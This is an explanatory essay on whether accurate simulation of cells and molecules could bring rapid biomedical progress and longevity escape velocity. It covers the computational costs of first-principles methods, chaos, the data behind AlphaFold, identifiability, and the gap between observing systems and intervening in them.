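# Would accurate simulation bring rapid scientific progress and longevity escape velocity?

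## The argument from accurate simulation to rapid progress

Simulation means computing how a system will behave instead of observing it. Engineers simulate the air flowing over a wing, and forecasters simulate the atmosphere. A first-principles simulation starts from physical laws and is not fitted to data on the system under study. A learned simulator is a model trained on examples to predict the system's behaviour without solving the underlying equations.

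Some futurists and AI researchers think that good enough simulations of living things would speed up science. Researchers in biology and medicine spend much of their time waiting for cells to grow, mice to age, and patients to get better or worse. A computer that predicted the outcomes accurately could run the same experiments in hours, many at once, and problems that now take decades might take days. Two larger forecasts rely on this reasoning. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence makes progress too fast for earlier expectations to hold. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year, so that someone with twenty years left to live would still have at least twenty a year later. Friend (2025), in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, credits the biological theorist Aubrey de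 Grey with coining the phrase "longevity escape velocity" in 2004.

### From Vinge to the virtual cell

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that machines of greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that runaway progress would follow. His best analogy came from evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, in which "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can run what-ifs in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such what-ifs at far higher speeds would bring a change as large as the one from animals to humans. In the best outcome he could imagine, immortality "would be achievable".

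Vinge was writing about thought in general, and the runaway progress he described comes from intelligent machines designing still more intelligent ones, an idea he took from the statistician I. J. Good. But his comparison of thought with natural selection includes a tradeoff that matters for the whole argument. Thinking through a what-if is faster than natural selection, but the result is only as good as the thinker's understanding of the world. Natural selection can't be mistaken about the world, because the testing happens there. Vinge also doubted that speed was enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

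The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has literal simulations in mind. *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (Kurzweil, 2024) starts from AI that already helps to discover and design drugs. He expects that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce "some key safety and efficacy data in hours", where clinical trials typically need years. He then expects trials on people to give way to in silico trials, which test a treatment on simulated patients. Kurzweil grants that a simulation might miss a medical fact and pass a dangerous drug as safe. But he argues that simulated trials could include vastly more patients, with many combinations of illness and background, so doctors could learn how a treatment is likely to affect each kind of person. He expects bureaucratic resistance but thinks the technology will prevail.

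In this account, the drugs of the 2020s do not cure ageing but keep people alive until the 2030s, when medical nanorobots, tiny machines in the bloodstream, would destroy pathogens and take over the work of failing organs. That is how "the most diligent and informed people" reach escape velocity by around 2030, or by about 2032 in the version that Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*. The argument therefore depends only partly on simulators. A simulator might help to design a nanorobot, but someone would still have to build it and show that it works in a body.

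Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, makes a narrower version of the argument. For more than twenty years he has wanted a virtual cell, a simulation realistic enough for biologists to experiment on. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he imagines experiments that run perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in the "wet lab", where people handle real cells and chemicals. Researchers would explore ideas in the simulation and use the laboratory for validation, which means checking predictions against measurements that were not used to build the model.

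Hassabis has given two figures for the speed-up he hopes for. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he calls a hundredfold speed-up "the dream". *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by February 2026 he believed moving drug discovery into simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient". In the same interview, he predicted a new golden era of discovery in ten to fifteen years, with AI curing major diseases.

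He plans to get there in steps. AlphaFold 2 predicted the static shape of single proteins, and AlphaFold 3 predicts how the molecules of life interact in pairs. The next step might be to model a pathway, which is a whole cascade of interactions, then a yeast cell, and eventually an entire organism. In November 2024 he thought a virtual cell was "maybe ten years away", Pharmaceutical Technology reported. His drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs (2026), raised $5 billion in November 2026, partly to extend what it calls foundational simulation models and partly to take its first drug candidates into clinical trials, where even molecules designed with a simulator are, for now, still tested on people.

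### The six premises

Put together, these accounts rest on six premises, and any one of them could fail while the others held.

1. Researchers can build an accurate simulator. Accuracy depends on the question. Hassabis hopes that a virtual cell can work at the level of proteins and ignore individual atoms, and he expects to need several linked simulations, because some processes in a cell are far faster than others.
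2. They can get the data to build it and to check it. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures, which structural biologists had spent thirty to forty years working out with very expensive equipment.
3. Searching with the simulator finds solutions that work in reality. This asks more than accuracy on average. A search picks out whatever scores best, and some candidates will score well only because the simulator is wrong about them.
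4. The simulator can replace the slow tests, including trials on people.
5. What remains slow does not dominate. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop and a simulator can take over nine of them. If it does that work a hundred times faster, the ten years shrink to about thirteen months. If it does the work a thousand times faster, they shrink to just over twelve. The year that stayed slow sets the pace.
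6. For ageing, the gains come fast enough to outrun the calendar.

Kurzweil's argument requires all six, while Hassabis's virtual cell requires only the first three and enough of the fifth to make the effort worthwhile. Hassabis does not need a simulator to replace the final check.

### The case for the argument

Once an accurate simulator exists, running another experiment takes computer time but no reagents, animals or volunteers. A simulated patient does not need ten years to develop a disease, and thousands of simulated patients can be run in parallel. Researchers can restore exactly the same starting conditions, change one thing, and attribute any difference in the result to that change. In a real trial, they cannot compare how the same patient would do over the same week on the drug and on the placebo. They can also stop a first-principles simulation at any moment and read off any quantity,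 while many laboratory measurements destroy the cell being measured. A learned simulator, however, returns only the quantities its developers trained it to predict.

CellGemma, which Google DeepMind released on 1 December 2026, is an AI virtual cell, a learned simulator meant to predict how a cell responds to perturbations such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. Researchers used it to look for ways to make tumour cells display more of a surface marker called GPNMB, so that CAR T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack cells carrying a chosen marker, could find them. Ortiz (2026) reports in *New Google open model speeds cancer research* that the search ran over a million simulations, covering nearly 20,000 human genes and 15,000 drugs. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, then used real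 thyroid cancer cells to test perturbations that were absent from the model's training data. They found compounds that raised GPNMB and helped the CAR T cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. A laboratory can also screen genes and drugs on this scale, but it has to run new experiments for the next marker.

CellGemma is also a fairly imperfect simulator. Across 32 test settings that Wang and colleagues held back from training, it recovered 49% of the recoverable biological signal, compared with 33% for a baseline that predicts the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. Half the signal may be enough when candidates are then tested in a laboratory, because the simulator only has to move good candidates up the list and the tests can rule out its mistakes.

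Hassabis expects simulators to get much better than this because he thinks nature has structure that neural networks can learn. An average protein could in principle take roughly 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, far too many to try one by one, yet proteins fold in milliseconds in the body. He reasons that natural systems have structure because some kind of selection has acted on them, and he extends the idea from living things to mountains and the orbits of planets. His best evidence is AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of an unfamiliar protein within seconds. In about a year, his team ran it on all 200 million proteins known to science. He acknowledges in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that chaotic systems, where small differences at the start lead to unrelated outcomes, could be difficult to model.

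Critics of the argument tend to overlook that many of the slow tests are themselves poor models. Laboratory mice are convenient because they live only about two years, but as Friend notes, they do not have heart attacks or get Alzheimer's disease, and more than 80% of the treatments that researchers test on animals fail in people. A simulator of human biology would only have to model people better than mice do to be worth using in their place. Delay also matters because people die while drugs that would have saved them are still in testing. Unlike a skilled laboratory team, a simulator can be in every university at once. By Lichtenberg's account, more than three million researchers now use AlphaFold's predictions.

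### Three claims that need different evidence

A good deal of confusion comes from running three claims together: that simulation helps, that it replaces experiment, and that it makes progress explosive.

The modest claim is that simulation helps, and even a rough simulator can be enough to make it true. Testing this claim means comparing how often a simulator's top-ranked candidates succeed in the laboratory with how often candidates chosen by a chemist's judgement or at random do, and checking whether the difference justifies the simulator's cost. The GPNMB compounds support the claim, but how strongly depends on how many compounds would have worked if the team had chosen them another way.

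Replacing experiments with simulation requires more. In Biohub's *Ground Truths podcast with Eric Topol*, Steve Quake, head of science at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, says that cell biology is now 90% experimental and 10% computational, and that AI can invert that ratio. Even then, a tenth of the work would still be experimental. Whether simulation can replace experiments depends on its predictive validity, the correlation between what a test or model predicts about a drug candidate and how the candidate performs in reality. The correlation has to hold for new kinds of candidate that are very different from those in the data used to build the model. Even a good correlation may not be enough to replace human trials, since one reason to run them is to catch drugs that look safe but do harm. The relevant evidence would be a blind test of the simulator on drugs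 known to be dangerous, with a count of how many it passed as safe.

Explosive progress is a different claim again, because it requires each advance to speed up the next. If simulators made research a hundred times faster, once, the rate of discovery would rise a hundredfold and then stay constant. Vinge's machines speed up each advance by designing their successors. Simulators might do the same if they led to discoveries that improved simulators, for example through better instruments or faster chips. One could look for this effect in fields that have long had good simulators, by checking whether, with the same money and number of people, their output kept accelerating or jumped and then levelled off.

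The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who promotes longevity research, expects progress to accelerate. Friend reports him telling a meeting of longevity clinics that the body has forty trillion cells, each running one to two billion chemical reactions a second, which is more than any human can understand. But he argued that robots will soon run a million experiments a day and that AI will make sense of the cell. The robots do physical experiments, so part of the speedup he expects comes from automation and doesn't depend on simulation. Eric Verdin, who heads the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, replied that the biological problems "also get exponentially harder as you go deeper". If Verdin is right, simulators could improve exponentially and still yield only steady progress.

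Escape velocity requires gains above a fixed threshold, year after year, but not strictly an explosion. The gains would have to show up in age-specific mortality, the chance that a person of a given age dies within a year, which makes escape velocity slow to test. It also makes ageing an awkward target for the method. Hassabis and Manyika discuss conditions for a problem to suit current AI, including a clear objective that a search can measure and push up or down. Friend writes that when Diamandis first considered a longevity prize, in 2007, there was no obvious way to compare rival therapies except by waiting to see how long the participants lived.

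## Simulating from the laws of physics: what accuracy costs

Physicists have known the laws that govern chemistry for about a century. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that determines how electrons arrange themselves around atomic nuclei, and therefore which molecules hold together and how they react. In his *Nobel Lecture*, the physicist Walter Kohn (1999) repeats a story in which Paul Dirac declared that chemistry had come to an end because the equation contained all of it, but added that the equation was unfortunately almost always too complicated to solve. Anyone who wants to simulate a cell from first principles faces the same difficulty.

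### The exponential wall

Electrons repel one another, so where one electron is likely to be depends on where all the others are. The exact description, called the wave function, therefore has to assign a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Each electron has three coordinates, so N electrons have 3N. If it takes p numbers to capture how the wave function varies along each coordinate, the whole description takes p<sup>3N</sup> numbers.

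Kohn put p at 3 or more. On that assumption, a computer that can handle a billion numbers can simulate six electrons, and he thought clever methods might raise this to about 20. For 100 electrons he estimated roughly 10<sup>150</sup> numbers, and warned that only the logarithm of such an estimate should be taken seriously. He called the obstacle an "exponential wall". Faster computers help little, because each extra electron multiplies the work by at least 27.

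The size of the systems that chemists can calculate exactly is growing slowly. They choose a finite set of orbitals, the states that an electron may occupy, and the exact answer for that set is a weighted mixture of every possible arrangement of the electrons among them. *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest energy of one magnesium atom, computed with 12 electrons in 100 orbitals. The calculation included about 10<sup>15</sup> arrangements, a thousand times more than the previous record, and took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer. Two magnesium atoms in the same detail would require 24 electrons in 200 orbitals, or about 6 × 10<sup>30</sup> arrangements.

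*Go Green* (2024) explains that only a tiny fraction of those arrangements significantly affects the energy, and that some methods search for that fraction and ignore the rest. Practical computational chemistry depends on approximations of this kind.

### What a better approximation costs

Kohn got around this problem with density functional theory (DFT), which he developed in the 1960s with Pierre Hohenberg and Lu Sham. DFT replaces the wave function with the electron density, the average concentration of electrons at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the formula for one part of the energy, which comes from the subtler ways that electrons avoid one another, so researchers approximate it. The simplest approximation is the local density approximation (LDA), which treats the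 electrons at each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density.

The band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, is a good test of these methods. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. LDA usually gets it badly wrong. A better method, GW, corrects a DFT result by calculating how an extra electron would move through the material (G) and how the other electrons would rearrange to screen its charge (W).

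In the standard versions, computing time grows as N³ for LDA and N⁴ for GW, where N is the number of electrons. If a 128-core computer needs one minute for an LDA calculation on 100 electrons, about what a simple oxide crystal requires, and GW takes a hundred times as long, the exponents determine the times for other numbers of electrons.

| Electrons | LDA (N³) | GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
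| 1,000 | nearly 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Neither method hits the exponential wall, and GW still becomes hopeless at 10,000 electrons, far fewer than a single large protein contains.

But the 19,000-year estimate is for one algorithm on one modest machine, and researchers have found much faster algorithms. *Towards GW Calculations on Thousands of Atoms* (Wilhelm, Golze and colleagues, 2021) presented a version whose computing time grows at a rate between N² and N³, and applied it to strips of graphene with up to 1,734 atoms. *Low-scaling GW calculations of quasi-particle energies for extended systems* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that another fast version agrees closely with the standard one on crystals. Random sampling reduces computing time the most. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces sums over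 tens of thousands of orbitals with averages over random mixtures of them, so computing time grows only slightly faster than N. It treated silicon clusters with up to 35,144 electrons in minutes on about 1,000 graphics processors, with a statistical error below 0.03 electronvolts (eV).

With N⁴ scaling, the 128-core machine would need about three million years for a cluster of that size. A machine a million times faster would still need three years, so most of the improvement comes from the algorithm. The comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because each run gives the energy of only one electronic state. Still, the table's figures were not fixed limits, since the new method improved on them within a few years.

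### The errors that remain

A faster algorithm for GW still reproduces GW's errors. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) used several million processor-hours to compare four versions of GW with measured band gaps. LDA makes gaps about 50% too small. A version of GW that repeats the calculation until its input and output agree makes them about 15% too large. The most elaborate version, which also includes the attraction between an excited electron and the hole it leaves behind, was off by 0.31 eV on average, while the band gap of silicon is about 1.1 eV. On the 94 materials that every method could handle, the average error was 0.30 eV for the best GW and 0.58 and 0.82 eV for two of the best DFT methods. These were easy materials, since none was magnetic and the team limited its three most demanding methods to crystals with at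 most six atoms in the repeating unit.

Some of the accuracy is also luck. For diamond, the best GW calculation gives a band gap of 5.64 eV, within 3% of the measured 5.5 eV. But the calculation leaves out atomic vibrations, which lower the real gap by about 0.4 eV, and a second approximation happens to lower the computed gap by nearly as much. In copper chloride the vibrations matter little, so nothing offsets the second error, and the method gives 2.84 eV where the measured value is 3.4 eV. Good results on familiar materials therefore do not show whether the errors will cancel in a new one.

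The best simulations of solids can already reveal errors in laboratory measurements, although nobody can guarantee a band gap to within 1%. For barium oxide, Großmann and colleagues computed a gap of 4.07 eV, well below a published measurement of 4.8 eV. Two older measurements had found about 4.1 and 4.04 eV, and the sample behind the 4.8 eV result showed signs of surface contamination.

### Following atoms through time

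A band gap is a static property, but to see a protein fold or a drug bind to its target, researchers have to follow atoms as they move, usually with molecular dynamics. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A formula, called an interatomic potential or force field, gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. The slope of that energy gives the force on each atom. The computer uses Newton's laws to calculate where each atom moves over a short time step, then recalculates the forces and repeats.

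The time steps have to be very short. Bonds to hydrogen atoms vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds), and a simulation with steps too long to follow these vibrations becomes unstable. A typical step is two femtoseconds. If a cell divides every 100 minutes (6,000 seconds), simulating one cycle takes 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> steps, each of which has to update every atom.

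The landmark simulations fall far short of this. In 2010 the company D. E. Shaw Research used Anton, a computer it had built for such simulations, to follow one small protein for about a millisecond, which is one six-millionth of the cell cycle. In 2019 a team led from Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a billion atoms, enough for one gene and the proteins that package it, at a rate of about a nanosecond of simulated time per day. Simulating the cell cycle at that rate would take 16 billion years. Anton 3, which the company presented in 2021, can follow a million atoms for about 100 microseconds per day and would need more than 160,000 years to cover the cell cycle. Adding processors helps much more with size than with duration, because the time steps must be computed in order.

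The argument for rapid progress assumes that computing an outcome is faster than waiting for it. Simulating a cell atom by atom is far slower. The Anton 3 supercomputer runs almost a billion times slower than nature, even when simulating only a small fraction of a cell's atoms. A simulation can run faster than the cell only if it leaves out nearly everything, so its accuracy depends on whether its builders left out the right things.

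### Chaos and computational irreducibility

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a simulation starts with an error δ₀ in its description of the system, the error after a time t is about δ₀e<sup>λt</sup>, where λ measures how fast neighbouring histories separate. If the user can tolerate an error of at most Δ, the prediction stays useful for a time

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The useful span grows only logarithmically with the precision of the measurement. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, and each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount. The atmosphere is the most familiar example, but molecules behave the same way. Suppose that errors in a simulated liquid grow by a factor of e every picosecond, which is about the right order of magnitude. If the computer rounds its numbers at the sixteenth digit, the simulated positions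 of individual atoms become unreliable after about 37 picoseconds, and sixteen more digits would add only another 37.

Yet chemists get useful results from molecular dynamics runs millions of times longer than that, because they usually want averages over many possible histories, such as a melting point or how tightly a drug binds, rather than the position of a particular atom. Chaos makes each history unpredictable but can leave the averages almost unchanged. It is therefore more realistic to expect a medical simulator to predict how often a treatment works in patients of a certain kind than the day on which one patient's tumour will acquire a certain mutation.

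The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram describes a different limit, which applies even to someone who knows the starting state perfectly. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he explains that the only general way to find out what a computationally irreducible system will do is to run its underlying rules step by step. Wolfram thinks the world is full of such systems. If a cell is one of them, greater intelligence would not remove the need to carry out the steps.

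But Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system must contain infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can predict without following every detail. For example, astronomers can predict an eclipse without tracking the atoms in the Moon. He sees scientific progress as the discovery of more of these pockets. But researchers can't use this idea to tell in advance whether a question lies in a pocket. There may be a quick way to calculate a drug's effect on ageing, but the existence of infinitely many pockets doesn't guarantee that researchers will find it.

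### How much exactness a useful answer needs

Kohn himself gave one of the best replies to the exponential wall argument. He argued that the wave function of more than about a thousand electrons is not a legitimate scientific concept, but he conceded that the quantities chemists care about, such as the total energy, depend on very few variables. A wave function that is hopelessly wrong overall can still give an accurate energy. He suspected that this had to do with "nearsightedness", his term for the fact that the behaviour of electrons at one point depends mostly on what is close by.

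Nearsightedness also makes machine-learned force fields work. In older force fields, experts chose the formulas and tuned them for each kind of material. A learned force field is a neural network trained on energies and forces from quantum calculations, usually DFT. Because each atom responds mainly to its neighbours, a network trained on enough small structures can often handle large ones, and the computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms.

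In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on up to 113 million structures. Training took roughly 100 to 750 hours of graphics-processor time, which is modest for data on this scale. On about 250,000 hypothetical solids absent from the training data, their best network differed from DFT by 19.7 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. Errors were larger for compounds of vanadium, chromium, manganese and iron, at 27 to 48 meV. Increasing the training data from 10.5 million structures to 113 million improved the predictions of stability less than expected, and the team concluded that more varied data and better calculations for these metals would help more. Learned force fields need far less computation per step than quantum calculations do, but each step covers no more simulated time, so the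 cell cycle still takes 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> steps.

A network can also imitate GW. Gong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning GW Quasiparticle Hamiltonians for Many-Body Excited-State Electronic Structure at Scale*, trained one that reproduces GW energies for diamond and gallium phosphide to within a few meV. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the size of the system, and they used it on crystals with thousands of atoms, including ones distorted by heat, where repeated GW calculations would take too much computation. However, Großmann and colleagues found that even the best GW differs from experiment by about 300 meV on average, and a network that reproduced GW perfectly would have that error too.

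A model can avoid this problem by learning from data more accurate than the method it replaces. Microsoft Research took this approach with Skala, a neural network that supplies the unknown part of the energy in DFT. The computer still solves the DFT equations, so Skala improves a physical simulation rather than replacing it. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from computationally demanding wave-function calculations on small molecules. On a standard set of 55 chemical tests, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.23 for the best of the more computationally demanding conventional methods listed in the paper. Skala also needs less computation than those methods. In benchmarks from Microsoft Research's *Broadening access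 to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT*, it runs as fast on graphics processors as r2SCAN, a popular method from a less computationally demanding and less accurate class.

Chemists usually want errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole, because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold. Skala's average error on one widely used set of barriers is 1.75 kilocalories per mole, enough to change a predicted rate almost 20-fold. It does better on the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, where its error is 0.92 for molecules of the kind it was trained on. Skala doesn't yet learn the weak, long-range attractions between molecules, which help hold drugs in their targets, and relies on a standard correction for them. The cost of these calculations has fallen much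 faster than their error, and Luise and colleagues note that chemists have been looking for a general method with errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole for more than 60 years.

### Quantum computers and the hardest cases

Quantum computers can represent a wave function without storing the exponentially large list of numbers that describes it. A register of N quantum bits can hold a state that would take 2<sup>N</sup> numbers to write down. In 1996 the physicist Seth Lloyd proved that a quantum computer could simulate how a quantum system changes over time using computing resources that grow only polynomially with the system's size, provided that each particle interacts directly with only a few others at a time. No known classical method can do this in general.

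Chemists more often want the state of lowest energy, for which the proofs are less encouraging. The standard quantum algorithm needs a starting guess that resembles the true state, and its chance of success is the square of the overlap between the two. A calculation in Kohn's lecture shows how quickly this chance can shrink as molecules are added, although he was not writing about quantum computers. If the guess for each of a hundred separate ten-electron molecules has an overlap of 0.99 with the true state, the combined overlap is 0.37. For a thousand molecules it is about 0.00005, so the algorithm's chance of success is a few in a billion. Better guesses may exist for the molecules that matter, but that is not certain. In 2023 Seunghoon Lee and colleagues reviewed the case for an exponential quantum advantage in finding lowest-energy states across chemistry and concluded that the evidence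 for it had yet to be found, partly because classical approximations already do well on many of the same molecules.

Theorists have also proved that some lowest-energy problems are so hard that even quantum computers would probably need exponential time. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that a fast, exact formula for the unknown part of DFT that worked for every system would solve this class of problems. So Skala's successors can keep improving, but almost certainly none will be both fast and exact for every system.

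Such proofs concern only the worst case, and a problem can be intractable in general even though nearly every example that people care about is easy. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a textbook hard problem, yet delivery companies routinely plan good routes. Living things may also be a favourable case, if Hassabis is right that selection has given them a structure that networks can learn. The worst case also matters less for a physical reason, which is that a material will not be in its lowest-energy state if that state is too hard to reach by natural processes. Window glass never becomes the crystal that would have the lowest energy, so a simulator of glass does not need to find it.

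The worst-case proofs therefore don't establish how hard biology is to simulate. The benchmarks are more informative, and they show that some difficult cases occur in nature. The metals that Kavanagh and colleagues found hardest include iron, which carries oxygen in haemoglobin, and manganese, which plants use to split water. Their electrons can settle into several arrangements with nearly the same energy, so a method with a small error can predict the wrong one.

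## Learning a simulator from data: how much data it takes

Researchers can avoid most of the computation in a first-principles simulation if they have enough examples of what the system does. They start with a flexible formula f, usually a neural network, which contains adjustable parameters θ. Each example pairs an input x, such as the sequence of a protein, with a measured output y, such as its shape. Training searches for the parameters that minimise the total error

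L(θ) = Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>),

where ℓ measures how far each prediction is from the measurement. After training the parameters stay fixed, and the network can turn a new input into a prediction within seconds. At no point does the computer solve Schrödinger's equation or follow atoms from one femtosecond to the next.

Training only penalises wrong outputs, so a network can predict well without finding the law behind the data. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes an experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong. A simulator like this may do well on systems similar to its examples, but we have little reason to trust it on anything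 else.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, is the main success of this approach. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that make up the protein chain. The program searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. The alignment contains clues to the shape, because amino acids that touch tend to evolve together. For example, when a mutation makes one of them larger, a later mutation may make its neighbour smaller.

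A neural network then builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Over 48 rounds, it uses the alignment and the table to revise each other. Jumper's team designed it to check the entries in threes, because two amino acids that are both close to a third can't be far apart. Another network turns the table into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, moves and rotates the pieces into place, and sets the angles of the side chains that stick out from the backbone. The program passes its result back through both networks several times, then returns the positions of the atoms and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

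In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a blind test whose organisers hand out the sequences of proteins with known but unpublished structures. Its median error for the backbone was 0.96 ångströms (10<sup>−10</sup> metres each), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold did this without a quantum simulation, which one might expect to need because proteins are quantum systems, as Hassabis points out in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* (March 2025). He therefore uses AlphaFold as evidence that networks can learn nature's patterns. But AlphaFold had unusually good data, and few other patterns in nature have similar data available.

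AlphaFold learned from roughly 150,000 protein structures, which Google DeepMind got free from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 with seven entries. The archive's American managers estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing the structures AlphaFold learned from would cost about $15 billion.

AlphaFold may not have needed its full training set. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues, who rebuilt the system as OpenFold, found that about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the training set, were enough for nearly full accuracy. However, they drew those chains from an archive that already covered a wide range of shapes, and they kept the sequence databases, which are far larger than the archive. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply when the alignment of related sequences given to AlphaFold contains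 fewer than about 30. Each of those sequences comes from a protein that works well enough for some organism to survive, and there is no comparable record of how cells respond to drugs.

AlphaFold 2 also has a narrow task. It predicts one static shape for each protein, while many proteins work by moving between several. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested it in 2022 on proteins known to switch between two folds, and 94% of its predictions matched one fold but not the other. AlphaFold 2 doesn't predict how the chain folds or how fast. It gives confident positions for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape. Knowing a protein's exact shape also isn't enough to tell whether blocking it would help a patient, because that depends on the rest of the body.

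### Measurements that fit more than one model

Suppose a biologist counts 1,000 copies of a protein in a cell and finds that the number stays constant. The cell might make 100 copies an hour and destroy 10% of its stock per hour, or it might make 1,000 an hour and destroy its stock ten times as fast. The count is the same either way, so measuring more cells would not show which is happening. Statisticians say that the two rates are not identifiable from the count. But if a drug stopped production, half the protein would be gone in about seven hours in the first case and about 40 minutes in the second.

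Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues showed in 2007 how common this problem is. They took 17 published models of processes in cells and calculated how much the output changed when they adjusted the parameters. Near the best fit, the squared change in output is roughly

λ<sub>1</sub>δ<sub>1</sub>² + λ<sub>2</sub>δ<sub>2</sub>² + … ,

where each δ is a step along a particular combination of the parameters, measured on a logarithmic scale, and λ is how sensitive the output is to that combination. Data can fix a combination to within an error proportional to 1/√λ. In every model the λ values were spread over many powers of ten, a pattern the team called "sloppy". If one λ is a million times smaller than another, its error is a thousand times larger. An experiment that determined one combination to within 1% would then leave the other uncertain by a factor of more than 20,000.

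Sloppiness is often harmless. In a model of how cells respond to growth factors, the team got precise predictions from very imprecise parameters, because the predictions depended on the same combinations of parameters that the data had fixed. Sloppiness becomes a problem when a new intervention depends on a combination the data didn't fix, as with the drug that stops production. More of the same data helps only slowly, but different experiments can help a great deal. In 2010 Joshua Apgar and colleagues studied a similar growth-factor model with 48 parameters and found that no single experiment could determine them all, while a well-chosen set of five could. They used simulated experiments and assumed more plentiful and precise measurements than biologists usually get, but their result suggests that choosing experiments well can matter more than running a lot of them.

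### Observation and intervention

All five of Apgar's experiments changed the cell, for example by turning genes down or up. Observing undisturbed cells is easier, but it often doesn't show what causes what. If genes A and B are always active together, then A may switch on B, B may switch on A, or a third gene may control both. A simulator trained on such cells will correctly predict that a cell with an inactive A has an inactive B, but it has no basis for predicting what happens to B when a drug shuts down A.

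This confusion has led to failed drugs. People with more HDL cholesterol in their blood have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer developed a drug, torcetrapib, that raised HDL by 72%. The company stopped its trial of about 15,000 people in 2006 after 93 of those taking the drug had died, compared with 59 in the control group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which may explain the harm. But a similar drug without much of that side effect, dalcetrapib, raised HDL by about a third and did not reduce heart problems. A model trained on millions of health records would have learned to associate high HDL with healthy hearts, which would have been accurate for people who had not taken the drugs but not for those who had.

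Data from interventions, also called perturbation data, avoid this problem, but there are far too many possible interventions to try them all. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Biologists can switch them off one at a time in 20,000 experiments, but there are about 200 million pairs and 1.3 trillion triples. If a reliable reading takes 100 cells, testing every pair would require 20 billion cells. Testing every triple would require more than 130 trillion, over three times as many as there are in a human body. Even then, the data would cover only one type of cell at one moment.

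A simulator could predict the effects of most pairs of gene changes in yeast from single-gene experiments. Michael Costanzo and colleagues reported in 2016 on 23 million yeast strains, each with two altered genes. Only about 4% grew noticeably better or worse than the two separate changes would suggest. That 4% still amounted to some 900,000 interactions, which the team found by testing nearly all the pairs. In a follow-up study, Elena Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that yeast has about a hundred times as many interactions among three genes as among two, though the three-gene interactions tend to be weaker.

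### Three frames of a falling apple

A more intelligent machine would need less data than a human scientist, but it is unclear how much less. In *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 and the stars begin to flicker in code, at one bit per second. The code is a picture of another universe, about four million bits in size, and the next picture arrives ten years later. By the third picture, physicists have largely worked out that universe's laws of motion. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

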